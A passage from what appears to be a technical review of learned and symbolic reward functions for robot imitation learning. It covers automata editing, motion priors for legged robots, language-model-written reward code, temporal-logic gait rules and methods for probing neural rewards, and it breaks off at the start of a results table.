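The prior knowledge makes performance comparisons harder to interpret, but it is less of a problem when the aim is to edit the reward, since an engineer needs named events to edit anything. When Liu and colleagues lowered the speed limit, they changed a rule they had written themselves. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) went further in *Learning and planning with logical automata* by editing an automaton that their method had learned from demonstrations.

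The method treats the automaton's state as a hidden variable and infers the number of states, the transitions and the reward of each state from the expert's movements, without adversarial training. A planner then computes the best action for every combination of location and automaton state. It uses the same transitions that an engineer sees, so if the engineer edits them, the planner can compute a new policy without new demonstrations.

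In one of Araki and colleagues' tasks, a robotic arm packs a lunchbox, first with a sandwich and then with a banana. The automaton changes state when the arm grasps the sandwich and again when the arm drops it into the box, and then does the same for the banana. An engineer could reverse the order by swapping "grasped sandwich" and "grasped banana" on the two transitions. Araki and colleagues report that changes to the learned transitions had predictable effects in a driving simulation and on a real robotic arm, which packed lunchboxes and opened a locked cabinet. They also report that they could correct unsafe behaviour the method had learned from faulty demonstrations.

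Araki and colleagues' method can also learn about obstacles, which Liu and colleagues' formula for the wheeled robot left out. An expert who avoids an obstacle never triggers the event "hit the obstacle", so the obstacle doesn't appear in a list of events. But avoiding it makes the expert's path longer. Because the method takes the path into account, it can infer that hitting the obstacle leads to a state with a low reward. An engineer can then see this rule in the automaton and keep it when changing the rest of the task.

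These edits work under favourable conditions. The method is given the event at each location and the way the robot moves between locations, and the arm already has a programmed routine for grasping. The method's designers also made the edits themselves. Wang and Atanasov's automaton would be much harder to edit, because a single matrix entry need not correspond to any one stage of the task. Zhou and Li's sketches should be easier, as every number belongs to a named event, but a GAIL-style policy has no planner to recompute its actions, so the agent would have to train again after each edit. As the three ObstructedMaze sketches show, a sensible-looking change to a reward can make that training go worse.

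## Symbolic and neural rewards compared on walking robots

In a maze, a person can list the events that matter, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, but walking has few such events. A four-legged robot typically has twelve motors, all moving continuously, and a good walk depends on how they move together. GAIL did badly in the mazes, but closely related methods do well at walking, including on real robots. In the studies below, symbolic rewards for walking, whether learned or written in temporal logic, were tested only in simulation.

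### A discriminator for style

The simplest reward for walking depends only on how closely the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds match the command, so anyone can read it. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tried this reward on a simulated four-legged robot, the A1. The robot matched the commanded speeds by vibrating its legs violently against the ground. The team didn't try this policy on the real robot.

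Engineers usually prevent such behaviour by adding terms to the reward. The hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues used for comparison has 13 of these terms, including penalties for large torques, sudden changes of action and collisions, and each has its own weight to tune. They replaced all 13 with a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd. The technique, called adversarial motion priors, comes from computer animation.

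This discriminator compares pairs of successive states, (s, s′), because a recording of a dog contains no motor commands. Its output is a score d, which training pushes towards 1 for the dog's motion and −1 for the robot's:

```
loss  =  average of (d − 1)² over the dog's transitions
       + average of (d + 1)² over the robot's transitions
       + gradient penalty

style reward  =  max( 0,  1 − 0.25·(d − 1)² )
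```

The gradient penalty keeps d from changing steeply around the recorded motions, which makes training more stable. Without the penalty, the optimal d would be 2D − 1, where D is the output of GAIL's optimal discriminator on the same transitions, and the style reward would be 1 − (1 − D)². This reward is 0.94 where D is 0.75 and 0.19 where D is 0.1. It can't exceed 1, whereas GAIL's usual reward has no upper limit. The style reward still depends on how the learner moves. Once the robot moves exactly like the dog, D is 0.5 everywhere and every transition earns 0.75.

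The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the reward for following the command. The command reward doesn't change during training, so it still encourages the robot to follow commands after the style reward has flattened out. It also lets the robot walk at speeds that the dog's recordings don't include.

In simulation, Escontrela and colleagues measured the speed that each policy reached and its cost of transport, which is the power it used divided by its weight times its speed:

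| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, motion prior | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed, hand-written style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed, no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost, motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost, hand-written style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost, no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

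The motion prior lowered energy use by 21% to 32% compared with the hand-written 13-term reward, with similar errors in speed. On the real A1, the policy followed a route with sharp turns and changed from a pace to a canter when the command rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. The 13-term reward is a short program that a person can read, so a neural reward outperformed a symbolic one in this comparison. However, a person wrote the symbolic reward without any data from the dog. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the low energy use partly to evolution having made the dog's gait efficient.

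More recent work has applied motion priors to humanoids. Ge, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CWI*, trained two discriminators for a full-size robot, one on about ten clips of people walking and one on about ten clips of squatting. Each scores four successive frames of the lower body. A hand-written rule selects the squatting discriminator when the commanded velocity is zero and the walking one otherwise. Hand-written rewards cover speed, height and how closely the arms follow a reference. The real robot, steered by a person through a virtual-reality headset, squatted to pick up toys, opened a door and hung cups on a rack.

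The structure resembles a reward machine with a neural network at each node. A person can tell from it when the robot should walk or squat, but not what counts as a good walk.

*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changed the discriminator's inputs from joint motion to the motion of the robot's centre of mass, its momentum, its contact forces and which parts touch the ground. These are all named engineering quantities, but a network still combines them. Compared with an ordinary motion prior, the strongest baseline, the change raised the push that the humanoid could withstand in 80% of trials by 16.7%, and cut recovery time by 47.9% and speed error by 35.4%. *DAMP* (2026) also uses motion priors, and its humanoid, N2, crossed every obstacle in a real competition arena.

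A high style reward does not prove that a policy imitates well, though. Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, on 1.95 seconds of dog recordings. They report that the reinforcement-learning algorithm soft actor-critic earned higher imitation rewards than the more usual PPO. But each training run has its own discriminator, so a policy may score higher because it moves more like the dog or because its discriminator is worse at telling the robot's motion from the dog's. Their plots of joint angles and foot contacts, which compare the robot with the dog directly, are better evidence.

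### Reward code from a language model

The most direct comparison between GAIL and a learned symbolic reward on walking tasks comes from Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a project at Apple. The reward is a Python program that a language model writes after looking at demonstrations. In the experiments, Sapora and colleagues gave the model no description of the task. The method has four steps:

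1. Show the language model some of the expert's trajectories and some from a random policy, and ask for programs that give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others.
2. Score each program with the loss from AIRL, which is the average of log D over the expert's states plus the average of log(1 − D) over the others.
3. Pick programs at random, favouring high scores, and ask the language model to correct them. The prompt includes the program, some states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them. Keep the best programs and repeat.
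4. Train a policy on the best program, add the policy's trajectories to the negative examples, and return to step 2.

The third step is an evolutionary search, because a program's text has no gradient to follow. Suppose the policy's probability π(a|s) is 0.5 for every action in the data. A program that gives 2 to the expert's states and −2 to the others scores about −0.3, and one that swaps these values scores about −4.3. The search picks a program with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so it picks the first about 55 times as often as the second.

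The fourth step serves the same purpose as the adversarial loop of Liu and colleagues, because it shows the language model mistakes that no random policy would make. A random policy falls over at once, so a program could tell it from an expert walker just by checking whether the robot is upright. A learner trained on that program might stand still, and its trajectories would show that being upright is not enough. Sapora and colleagues repeated this step ten times on the walking tasks, changing the program only if it scored badly on the new trajectories.

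They tested the method on four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The scores are average returns under each task's true reward, with standard deviations over five runs. The first column shows a policy trained directly on the true reward, and the numbers after GAIL and AIRL are expert trajectories:

| | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
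|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 ± 54 | 2143 ± 80 | 2106 ± 76 | 1902 ± 183 | 2056 ± 92 | 2028 ± 82 |
| Walker | 2675 ± 292 | 2072 ± 576 | 2229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1982 ± 101 | 2108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6239 ± 237 | 5707 ± 210 | 6085 ± 804 | 3871 ± 408 | 5521 ± 674 | 4308 ± 306 |
| Humanoid | 6455 ± 302 | 5809 ± 106 | 5921 ± 301 | 4772 ± 251 | 6521 ± 337 | 6512 ± 291 |

Both versions of GRACE scored lower than GAIL and AIRL on Humanoid, although Sapora and colleagues claim that GRACE "matches or outperforms" established methods such as GAIL. The claim appears in the version of their paper presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GAIL with 200 trajectories scored 6521, and the two versions of GRACE scored 5809 and 5921, which is 9% to 11% lower.

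GRACE's leads over GAIL with 200 trajectories on Hopper, Walker and Ant could easily be chance. With five runs each, these gaps are at most about 1.6 times their standard errors. The only clear difference between the two methods is on Humanoid, where GAIL leads by 3.0 to 4.5 times the standard error. There is stronger evidence that GRACE outperforms AIRL on Ant, where both versions of GRACE scored at least 1,399 points more.

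GRACE compares better with GAIL when demonstrations are scarce. With ten trajectories, GAIL scored lower than both versions of GRACE on every task, and less than half as much on Walker. The ICLR version of the paper omits the column with these results, although they support the claim that GRACE needs less data.

The symbolic rewards needed fewer demonstrations, but each took about 2,000 calls to a language model, consistent with the population of 20 programs and 100 generations that Sapora and colleagues list. For someone with a large archive of motion capture, those calls may cost more than the extra demonstrations.

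Sapora and colleagues suspect that GRACE struggles on Humanoid because the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. They let the model write a debugging function that compares the expert's states with the learner's, using statistics such as the mean and percentiles of each measurement. This worked on the smaller robots, but summarising each measurement separately can't show how two joints move together, and a humanoid has many more joints to coordinate than a hopper.

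### Reading the hopper's reward

The generated program for Hopper has 14 terms, each involving one measurement from the simulator. It refers to the measurements by number, as state[0], state[1] and so on. These are the lines for the first measurement, with the comments shortened:

```
reward += minimum(0, state[0]) * 2.0      # bonus for negative feature 0
reward -= maximum(0, state[0]) * 2.0      # penalty for positive feature 0
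reward -= maximum(0, -state[0]) * 0.5     # avoid over-rewarding
```

The first comment is wrong. If state[0] is −0.4, the minimum of 0 and −0.4 is −0.4, so the line adds −0.8 to the reward. The third line subtracts another 0.2, for a total of −1.0. If state[0] is +0.4, the total is −0.8. The program therefore penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones, although the comment describes a bonus for negative values. The comment for state[1] has the same mistake. A reader who relied on the comments instead of the arithmetic would get both terms backwards.

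A reader who understands the program's arithmetic still needs the simulator's documentation to learn what it rewards the hopper for doing. The largest bonus is 3 for each unit of state[5], which the comments describe only as a measurement that is typically positive for the expert. In the standard version of this task, state[5] is the hopper's forward speed. If Sapora and colleagues kept the standard order of measurements, the program mainly rewards moving forward, which would explain why it trains good hoppers.

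Other comments in the program describe large positive values of a measurement as a "learner indicator". The program includes these terms because some earlier learner had such values, and they may have nothing to do with good hopping. A discriminator written in symbols doesn't necessarily describe the task, as with the formula about scraping the walls.

### The same method in mazes

GRACE's programs are much easier to read in the BabyAI mazes, where the agent gets instructions such as "open the red door". One program gives 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest target in tiles. A person can check that the agent gains nothing by stopping short, because standing next to the target without facing it earns 0.5 per step. That is at most 50 over a 100-step attempt, less than the 100 for finishing.

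Sapora and colleagues tested 20 levels, with eight expert trajectories per level for GRACE and 2,000 for GAIL. GRACE had a higher success rate on 16 levels and the same rate on the other four. A selection:

| Level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door by its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
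| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE sometimes outperformed the true reward because its programs can reward progress during an attempt, while the true reward arrives only at the end of a successful one.

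The comparison with GAIL is seriously confounded because the two rewards had different inputs. GRACE's program read a grid of codes that gave the type and colour of the object on every tile, and whether a door was locked. GAIL's reward was a small vision-language model that Sapora and colleagues fine-tuned on images of the maze, so it had to learn to extract this information from pixels. GAIL had 250 times as many demonstrations, which partly makes up for this, but nobody can tell from these scores whether code beats a network. Training a small network on the same grid would be a fairer test.

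The language model may also have seen public BabyAI code during its training. Sapora and colleagues designed the three levels marked "new" to address this. On two of them, even an agent trained on the true reward almost never succeeded, so they are weak tests of GRACE. On the third, GRACE's agent succeeded less than half as often as the one trained on the true reward.

Reading the programs revealed some mistakes. For the level with two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent should open them. Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, which may explain the mistake, since two open doors look the same whichever opened first. A random agent would also rarely open both doors in the wrong order, so no negative example would expose the error. Sapora and colleagues note that adding one such example fixes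 it, and an engineer who saw the missing condition in the code would know which example to add.

A reward function written as code can also be long. In a third set of tests, on a phone's clock app, the reward for setting a timer was about 220 lines long, and many of those lines were for finding digits in the text on the screen.

### Expression trees and gait rules

An expression tree is a more compact symbolic form, in which the leaves are measurements or constants and each branching point is an operation such as addition or multiplication. For example, a tree can represent the reward "speed minus a small multiple of the squared torques". Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka learned symbolic trees as rewards from expert data in *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Symbolic Rewards* (2023), and tested them on MuJoCo tasks. Trees suit walking because they take continuous measurements directly and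 don't need a list of events. But a tree that uses only the present state has no memory, so its reward can't depend on the order in which the feet land.

Temporal logic can describe that order. In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) wrote rewards in STL for Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google. They wanted one policy to use three gaits: a walking trot up to 0.7 metres per second, a trot up to 1.7, and a bound at higher speeds. Diagonally opposite legs move together in a trot, while in a bound the forelegs land together, followed by the hind legs.

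Atasever and colleagues wrote the formulas by hand and left the thresholds blank. One rule for the walking trot is that at least three feet must have been on the ground at some recent moment. The bound required six conditions, on quantities such as the share of time with no foot on the ground and the share with only the hind feet down. They then set the thresholds using 50 expert trajectories per gait, generated by three policies they had already trained for this purpose. Much as in Zhou and Li's sketches, the demonstrations determined only the thresholds.

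At each step, the reward combines the robustness of these rules over the last 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. It departs from the formulas in two ways. First, it replaces the minimum within each group of rules with a smooth substitute that, unlike the network Liu and colleagues used, can score a violation as a success. Second, it adds up separate scores for safety, speed and gait, so a robot can make up for a poor gait with better speed, which a strict "and" wouldn't allow.

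A robot can match the commanded speed without using the expected gait, so it matters to check both. Atasever and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the average speed was within 15% of the command, and judged the gait separately from videos. With Barkour's standard hand-written reward, the robot succeeded at 1.9 metres per second but never changed to a bound. With their STL reward, it used the expected gait across the range, with 100% success up to 2.0 metres per second and 70% at 2.1. It used about twice as much energy as with the standard reward at the lowest speed, but less from 1.3 metres per second up.

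In the follow-up, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, write the formulas instead. Expert trajectories again set the thresholds, and a filter discarded any formula that the experts violated more than half the time. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also wrote a reward directly as code. These are the results at nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second:

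| Reward | Followed the command | Expected gait |
|---|---|---|
| STL by hand | at all speeds | at all speeds |
| STL by Qwen 3.6 | at all speeds | only from 1.6 up |
| STL by GPT-5.5 | up to 1.6 | up to 1.3, partly at 1.6 |
| Code by GPT-5.5 | up to 1.6 | up to 0.7 |

The two language models' formulas failed in opposite ways, and the hand-written ones did best. When Atasever and colleagues did not specify a gait, the robot followed the command at every speed with both GPT-5.5's formulas and its code. But it used a gait like a bound even at 0.3 metres per second, moving its legs rapidly and bobbing up and down. As with the vibrating A1, the success rate did not reflect an obvious fault. A discriminator trained on recordings of slow walking would probably have penalised this motion without anyone having to describe the fault.

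The method has no way to correct this fault. Its filter removes formulas that are too strict for the experts, but it can't detect formulas that are too loose, because it doesn't use the learner's trajectories. In an adversarial method, the bobbing robot's trajectories would become negative examples that the next formula would have to reject. Neither study includes a motion prior or GAIL as a baseline, so they don't show how STL compares with a neural discriminator.

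The Barkour experiments also show how hard it is to predict behaviour from a readable reward. The length of the time window is a single number in the formula. In the first study, windows of one or five steps gave almost perfect speeds but not consistently the right gait, while windows of ten steps or more produced the right gait. In the follow-up, lengthening the window from 1 step to 30 cut the success rate of Qwen's formulas from 100% to 28%. Atasever and colleagues suggest that a long window keeps penalising the robot for a mistake it has already corrected, because the "always" operator takes the worst value in the window.

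The window length also affects changes of gait. With a ten-step window, the robot switched from a trot to a bound in 50% to 90% of attempts, depending on the speeds, but from a bound to a trot in at most 10%. With a 20-step window, it switched from a trot to a bound in at most 30% of attempts and from a bound to a trot in at least 85%. No window tested worked well for both changes, and this seems hard to predict from the formula.

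### Why gaits are hard to put into symbols

None of these walking studies learned the structure of a temporal-logic formula or an automaton from demonstrations. GRACE learned code, and Bougie and colleagues learned trees. In the Barkour studies, a person or a language model wrote the formulas, and the demonstrations set only the thresholds. Atasever and colleagues mention earlier work on four-legged robots that used logical rules or reward machines, mostly defined by which feet touch the ground. Learned automata have succeeded in mazes, but this is weak evidence about walking, because the two problems differ in ways that matter for symbolic rewards.

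Foot contacts, the most obvious events in walking, can describe a gait's rhythm. A reward machine for trotting needs only two states, one for each diagonal pair of feet, and could give a reward of 1 whenever the pairs alternate. But it would reward gentle and violent landings equally. A robot that tapped its feet on the spot ten times a second would receive five times as much reward as one that trotted forward with two landings a second. An engineer could add rules for forward speed, impact and height, but the result would resemble the 13 hand-written terms that Escontrela and colleagues replaced.

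The rest of the motion is in the joints, and much of it consists of relationships between them. Suppose an expert's hip angle ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 radians, and its knee angle is always within 0.1 of twice the hip angle. Separate limits on the two joints, from −0.5 to 0.5 for the hip and from −1.1 to 1.1 for the knee, are easy to read, but the expert never uses about 91% of the combinations they allow. STL can express the relationship exactly by limiting the knee angle minus twice the hip angle. But a person or an algorithm first has to find that relationship among the 66 pairs of joints on a robot with twelve motors, and the knee may follow the hip with a delay. A neural discriminator can learn many such relationships at once from a few seconds of recordings, but nobody can then read them from the network.

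## What can be learned by inspecting a neural reward

Anyone with a copy of a neural reward can learn something about it without reading its weights, by feeding it different situations and looking at the numbers it outputs. Researchers have done this with rewards for mazes, video games, walking and a tabletop game. They often found out what the reward responds to, but that seldom told them how a robot trained on it would behave.

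### Changing the inputs

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly, to suggest what the network was using. They then tested those suggestions with hand-made inputs, often ones that could never occur in practice.

In one experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward in a small maze with a goal square in one of two corners. The agent earned 1 for moving onto the goal and 0 otherwise, and the network saw images from before and after each move. Predicting the reward correctly requires the "before" image, because the agent hides the goal once it stands on it, but a saliency map showed that the output depended almost entirely on the "after" image. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal is visible after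 the move and 1 if not. When they deleted the goal from the image, the network gave nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they drew two goals and put the agent on one of them, it gave nearly 0.

Probing can therefore reveal an incorrect rule that is simple enough to state in one sentence. Ordinary play in this maze would never have exposed the error, because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

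Michaud and colleagues could not tell from this discovery what an agent would do, though. In a new maze with two goals, the reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Agents trained on this seemingly broken reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave more reward than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues say the shortcut would be disastrous in a maze with an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would go straight to that object.

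They also blurred parts of the screen in two Atari games to see where blurring changed the network's reward most. In Breakout, this was usually around the ball. In Seaquest, it was the score display, which changes at the same moment as the game's reward, so the network could do well without learning anything about the game.

These networks learned from the true reward, which should be easier than learning from demonstrations. An adversarial reward is also more complicated because it compares the expert with the current learner.

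### A discriminator for a tabletop game

In Klask, each of two players moves a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the other's goal. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained GAIL on a simulation of a robot that plays the game. The discriminator's inputs included the positions and velocities of both pegs and the ball, and the speed the player commanded.

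Researchers probed the discriminator by taking moments from the expert's games, changing only the distance between the player's peg and the ball, and recording the discriminator's score. The score fell at every step as the distance grew, so the rank correlation was −1.0, the strongest possible. A person could reasonably conclude that the reward favours staying close to the ball.

The trained policy moved to the centre of the board and played passively. Against a copy of itself, it scored 0.12 goals per episode, and 20% of episodes ended with a player's peg in a goal, compared with 16% for behavioural cloning. Against the behavioural-cloning policy, however, the reported goals ratio was 1.36, apparently in the trained policy's favour. Each method had only one trained policy, so another training run might have gone differently.

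A rank correlation measures only the order of the scores, and the scores in this sweep barely differed:

| Peg's distance from the ball | Score before conversion to D | D | Usual GAIL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Farthest | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The per-step score varies by about 0.05 over the whole range of distances. The correlation would have been the same if the score had fallen from 9 to 0.

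Sohm and colleagues warn that their experiment can't establish whether this narrow range caused the poor play. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the learner could command up to 1 and did so on 99.65% of steps. They suggest that the discriminator may have separated the two by command speed alone. The sweep couldn't show this, because it varied only the distance. However, a rule that assigns every command above 0.2 to the learner would almost never be wrong, yet they report an accuracy of only 55% to 60%. This may be partly because they froze the discriminator whenever it classified more than 75% of the learner's samples correctly.

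The reward network also contained a potential-based part of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves the best policy unchanged. If the preference for closeness came from that part, it would have had little effect on which policy was best. The sweep measured only the combined score, so it doesn't show whether the preference came from that part either.

Finding one feature leaves most of the reward unexamined. The reward has 12 inputs for the state and two for the command, so trying ten values of each would give 10¹⁴ combinations. A sweep from one starting moment tests about ten of them. Closeness might raise the reward when the ball is in the opponent's half and lower it next to the player's own goal, so a sweep from another moment could look quite different.

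Sohm and colleagues propose that engineers probe a discriminator to find useful terms for a hand-written reward, even when the discriminator trains a poor policy. This seems plausible, but the reward that trained their synthetic expert already included closeness to the ball, so probing confirmed something they knew. A harder test would use a game whose important features the researchers don't know in advance.

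### Simplifying a reward without changing the best policy

A reward can also be hard to read because it contains a lot of potential shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to remove this shaping before plotting the reward. They treat the reward as a black box and train a second network, Φ, to make r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the mean absolute reward, which favours rewards that are mostly zero, and another is how much the reward changes from one step to the next.

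Consider a corridor of four tiles with the goal at tile 4 and γ = 0.9. These three rewards differ only by potential shaping:

| Move | Plain | Shaped by distance | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 to 4, the goal | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.17 |
| Average size | 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.07 |

The distance-shaped reward is the hardest to read and clearly worth simplifying, but it has two simple versions, the plain reward and the penalties. A person would infer from the plain reward that the robot should reach tile 4, and from the penalties that it should never turn back. Both descriptions are correct, and walking straight to the goal is best under either. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing people several simplified rewards instead of choosing one for them.

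Jenner and Gleave added shaping, some of it random, to simple rewards on a 10 × 10 grid, and their simplification method recovered rewards close to the originals. The method failed on a reward that AIRL had learned on the same grid. In theory it should have worked, at least if moves are deterministic and the expert maximizes its reward plus an entropy bonus, because AIRL's ideal reward, the logarithm of the expert's action probability, then differs from the expert's reward only by potential shaping. They conclude that AIRL had learned something other than a complicated version of the right reward. A failed simplification can therefore be useful, because it suggests that the remaining complexity reflects real error in the reward.

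The simplified reward can still mislead people about how a robot trained on the original reward will behave, because shaping can make the best policy much easier or harder to find.

Some rewards are hard to interpret even when plotted over the floor. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extract a reward from a policy that generates actions by removing noise from random ones. It proves that, under the paper's assumptions, the reward ranks the actions within each state correctly but includes an unknown offset for each state. A bright spot on the plot might therefore mark a good place for the robot or just a large offset.

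*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) keeps the original reward and compares a trajectory with an altered version of it, along with the reward each receives. This works for any type of reward, but each comparison covers only those two trajectories.

### What a walking reward depends on

In *Infer and Adapt*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2023) analysed a neural reward for Cassie, a two-legged robot, in simulation. They learned the reward by inverse reinforcement learning, without a GAIL discriminator, from demonstrations by a policy they had trained to follow a reference walk.

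They used integrated gradients, which divides a network's output among its inputs. The method moves all the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each one's contribution along the way. For the function x·y, with a baseline of zero and actual values of 2 and 3, each input is credited with 3 of the output of 6.

The method gave no meaningful results when applied directly to the reward. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the reward, with extra inputs that engineers care about, such as foot forces and the pitch of the pelvis. They allowed only positive weights, so raising an input can never lower the output. The four most important features were the sideways velocity of the robot's centre of mass, the pitch of the pelvis, and the forces on the left and right feet.

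Restricting the second network to positive weights makes it easier to analyse, but also prevents it from representing some obvious preferences. A walking robot should presumably keep its pelvis near some middle angle, but the network's output can only rise with the angle. Wu and colleagues say that the restriction doesn't compromise accuracy, but they don't report how closely the second network matched the reward. The ranking may therefore describe the second network better than it describes the reward.

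They then used both the reward and the ranking on rough ground. Adding the learned reward to a simple hand-written one roughly doubled Cassie's speed:

| Terrain | Hand-written reward (m/s) | With the learned reward (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly uneven | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Gradually uneven | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gravel | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The faster robot drifted sideways and hopped, with both feet briefly off the ground. Based on the analysis, Wu and colleagues added three reward terms for keeping Cassie's pelvis orientation, pelvis pitch and centre-of-mass velocity close to the reference walk, and the hopping largely stopped.

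This is a practical use of inspection, although it's unclear how much it contributed. Following a reference walk might steady a robot whichever features an engineer picks, and the researchers didn't test terms for low-ranked features. They also suspect that the robot drifted partly because the learned reward put too little emphasis on orientation, even though pelvis pitch ranked near the top. An importance score measures how strongly the output depends on a feature, but doesn't show which value of that feature the reward favours.

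### Rewards short enough to print

Researchers can learn a reward with so few terms that it needs no separate explanation, instead of explaining a large network. Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*. Their candidate terms are measurements from the simulator and products of up to three of them, which could give up to 1,139 candidates for a robot with 17 measurements. The researchers estimate how probable each expert trajectory is, keep the candidates that best predict this probability, and learn one weight for each by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

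This is their reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner:

```
R  =  (1.59 − 0.03·s0 + 0.57·s11 − 0.06·s16 + 0.21·s0² + 0.21·s0·s11) · s8
      + (0.31·s1 − 0.38·s2 − 0.83·s0·s2) · s6
      − 1.24·s9²  +  1.03·s10²·s5  +  0.57·s1·s3
```

Each s is a measurement, expressed in standard deviations from its average, and s8 is the forward speed. The reward mostly increases with speed, as it should, but a reader can find exceptions with a little algebra. In the standard version of the task, s11 is the turning speed of the back thigh. If it falls more than about 2.8 standard deviations below average while the other measurements in the first bracket are average, running faster lowers the reward.

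Even a formula this short is easy to misread. Baimukashev and colleagues describe s9 as an angular velocity and s2 as the angular velocity of a rotor. In the standard version, s9 is vertical speed and s2 is the angle of the back thigh. They also compare the negative weight on s16 to a penalty on effort, but that term penalises fast rotation of the joint in one direction and rewards it in the other.

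They compared the formulas with GAIL and AIRL, whose reward networks had 609 weights:

| | HalfCheetah | Walker | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the formula | 12 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Score with the formula | 5514 | 3108 | 2110 | 2236 |
| Score with AIRL | 5264 | 1856 | 1289 | −1189 |
| Score with GAIL | 2186 | 872 | 628 | −389 |
| Expert's score | 6806 | 4242 | 2901 | 1970 |

The formulas outscored the neural baselines on every task, but those baselines look weak. GAIL reached 22% of the expert's score on Hopper here, with 100 demonstrations. In Sapora and colleagues' tests, it reached 86% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward, with ten demonstrations. The setups differ, so this comparison is only rough.

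Baimukashev and colleagues also edited the learned weight on s8. Doubling it raised HalfCheetah's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the standard deviations range from 0.08 to 0.18, and they don't report what else changed in the robot's movement.

A GAIL-style discriminator can have the same readable form. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which is about language models, not robots, describes a discriminator that uses eight features of a response, such as its helpfulness and length. It also uses their squares and pairwise products, so it has 44 coefficients. Nine of them involve length, so even with this readable form, a reader has to combine several numbers to work out whether longer responses score higher.

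### A discriminator with a built-in safety structure

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, keep a neural network but give its output a fixed meaning. The network computes a number h(s), which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The discriminator scores each move from s to s′ using only h:

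```
score  =  h(s′) − h(s) + α·h(s)
```

With α = 0.2, a move that lowers h from 1.0 to 0.9 scores +0.10, while an equal drop from 0.2 to 0.1 scores −0.06. The robot may approach danger quickly from far away, but has to slow down as it gets close. If it is already in an unsafe state, raising h from −0.2 to −0.1 scores +0.06, so the score rewards moving back toward safety.

Control engineers call the score h a barrier function. If some available action always keeps h from going negative, a robot that starts in a safe state can stay safe. Here, training only encourages the right values on sampled data, so it doesn't prove that such an action always exists.

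The adversarial loop labels the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. This is crude, because it would label a learner's states as unsafe even if the learner drove perfectly. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the map may also reject safe behaviour that the expert rarely showed.

They tested the method on a small car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. MPAIL, one of the baselines, is a form of adversarial imitation that plans ahead. In simulation, the versions with a barrier function had no collisions, compared with 20.5% for GAIL and 12.3% for MPAIL, but plain AIRL had none either. On the real car, each method had 20 trials:

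| | Reached the goal | Collided |
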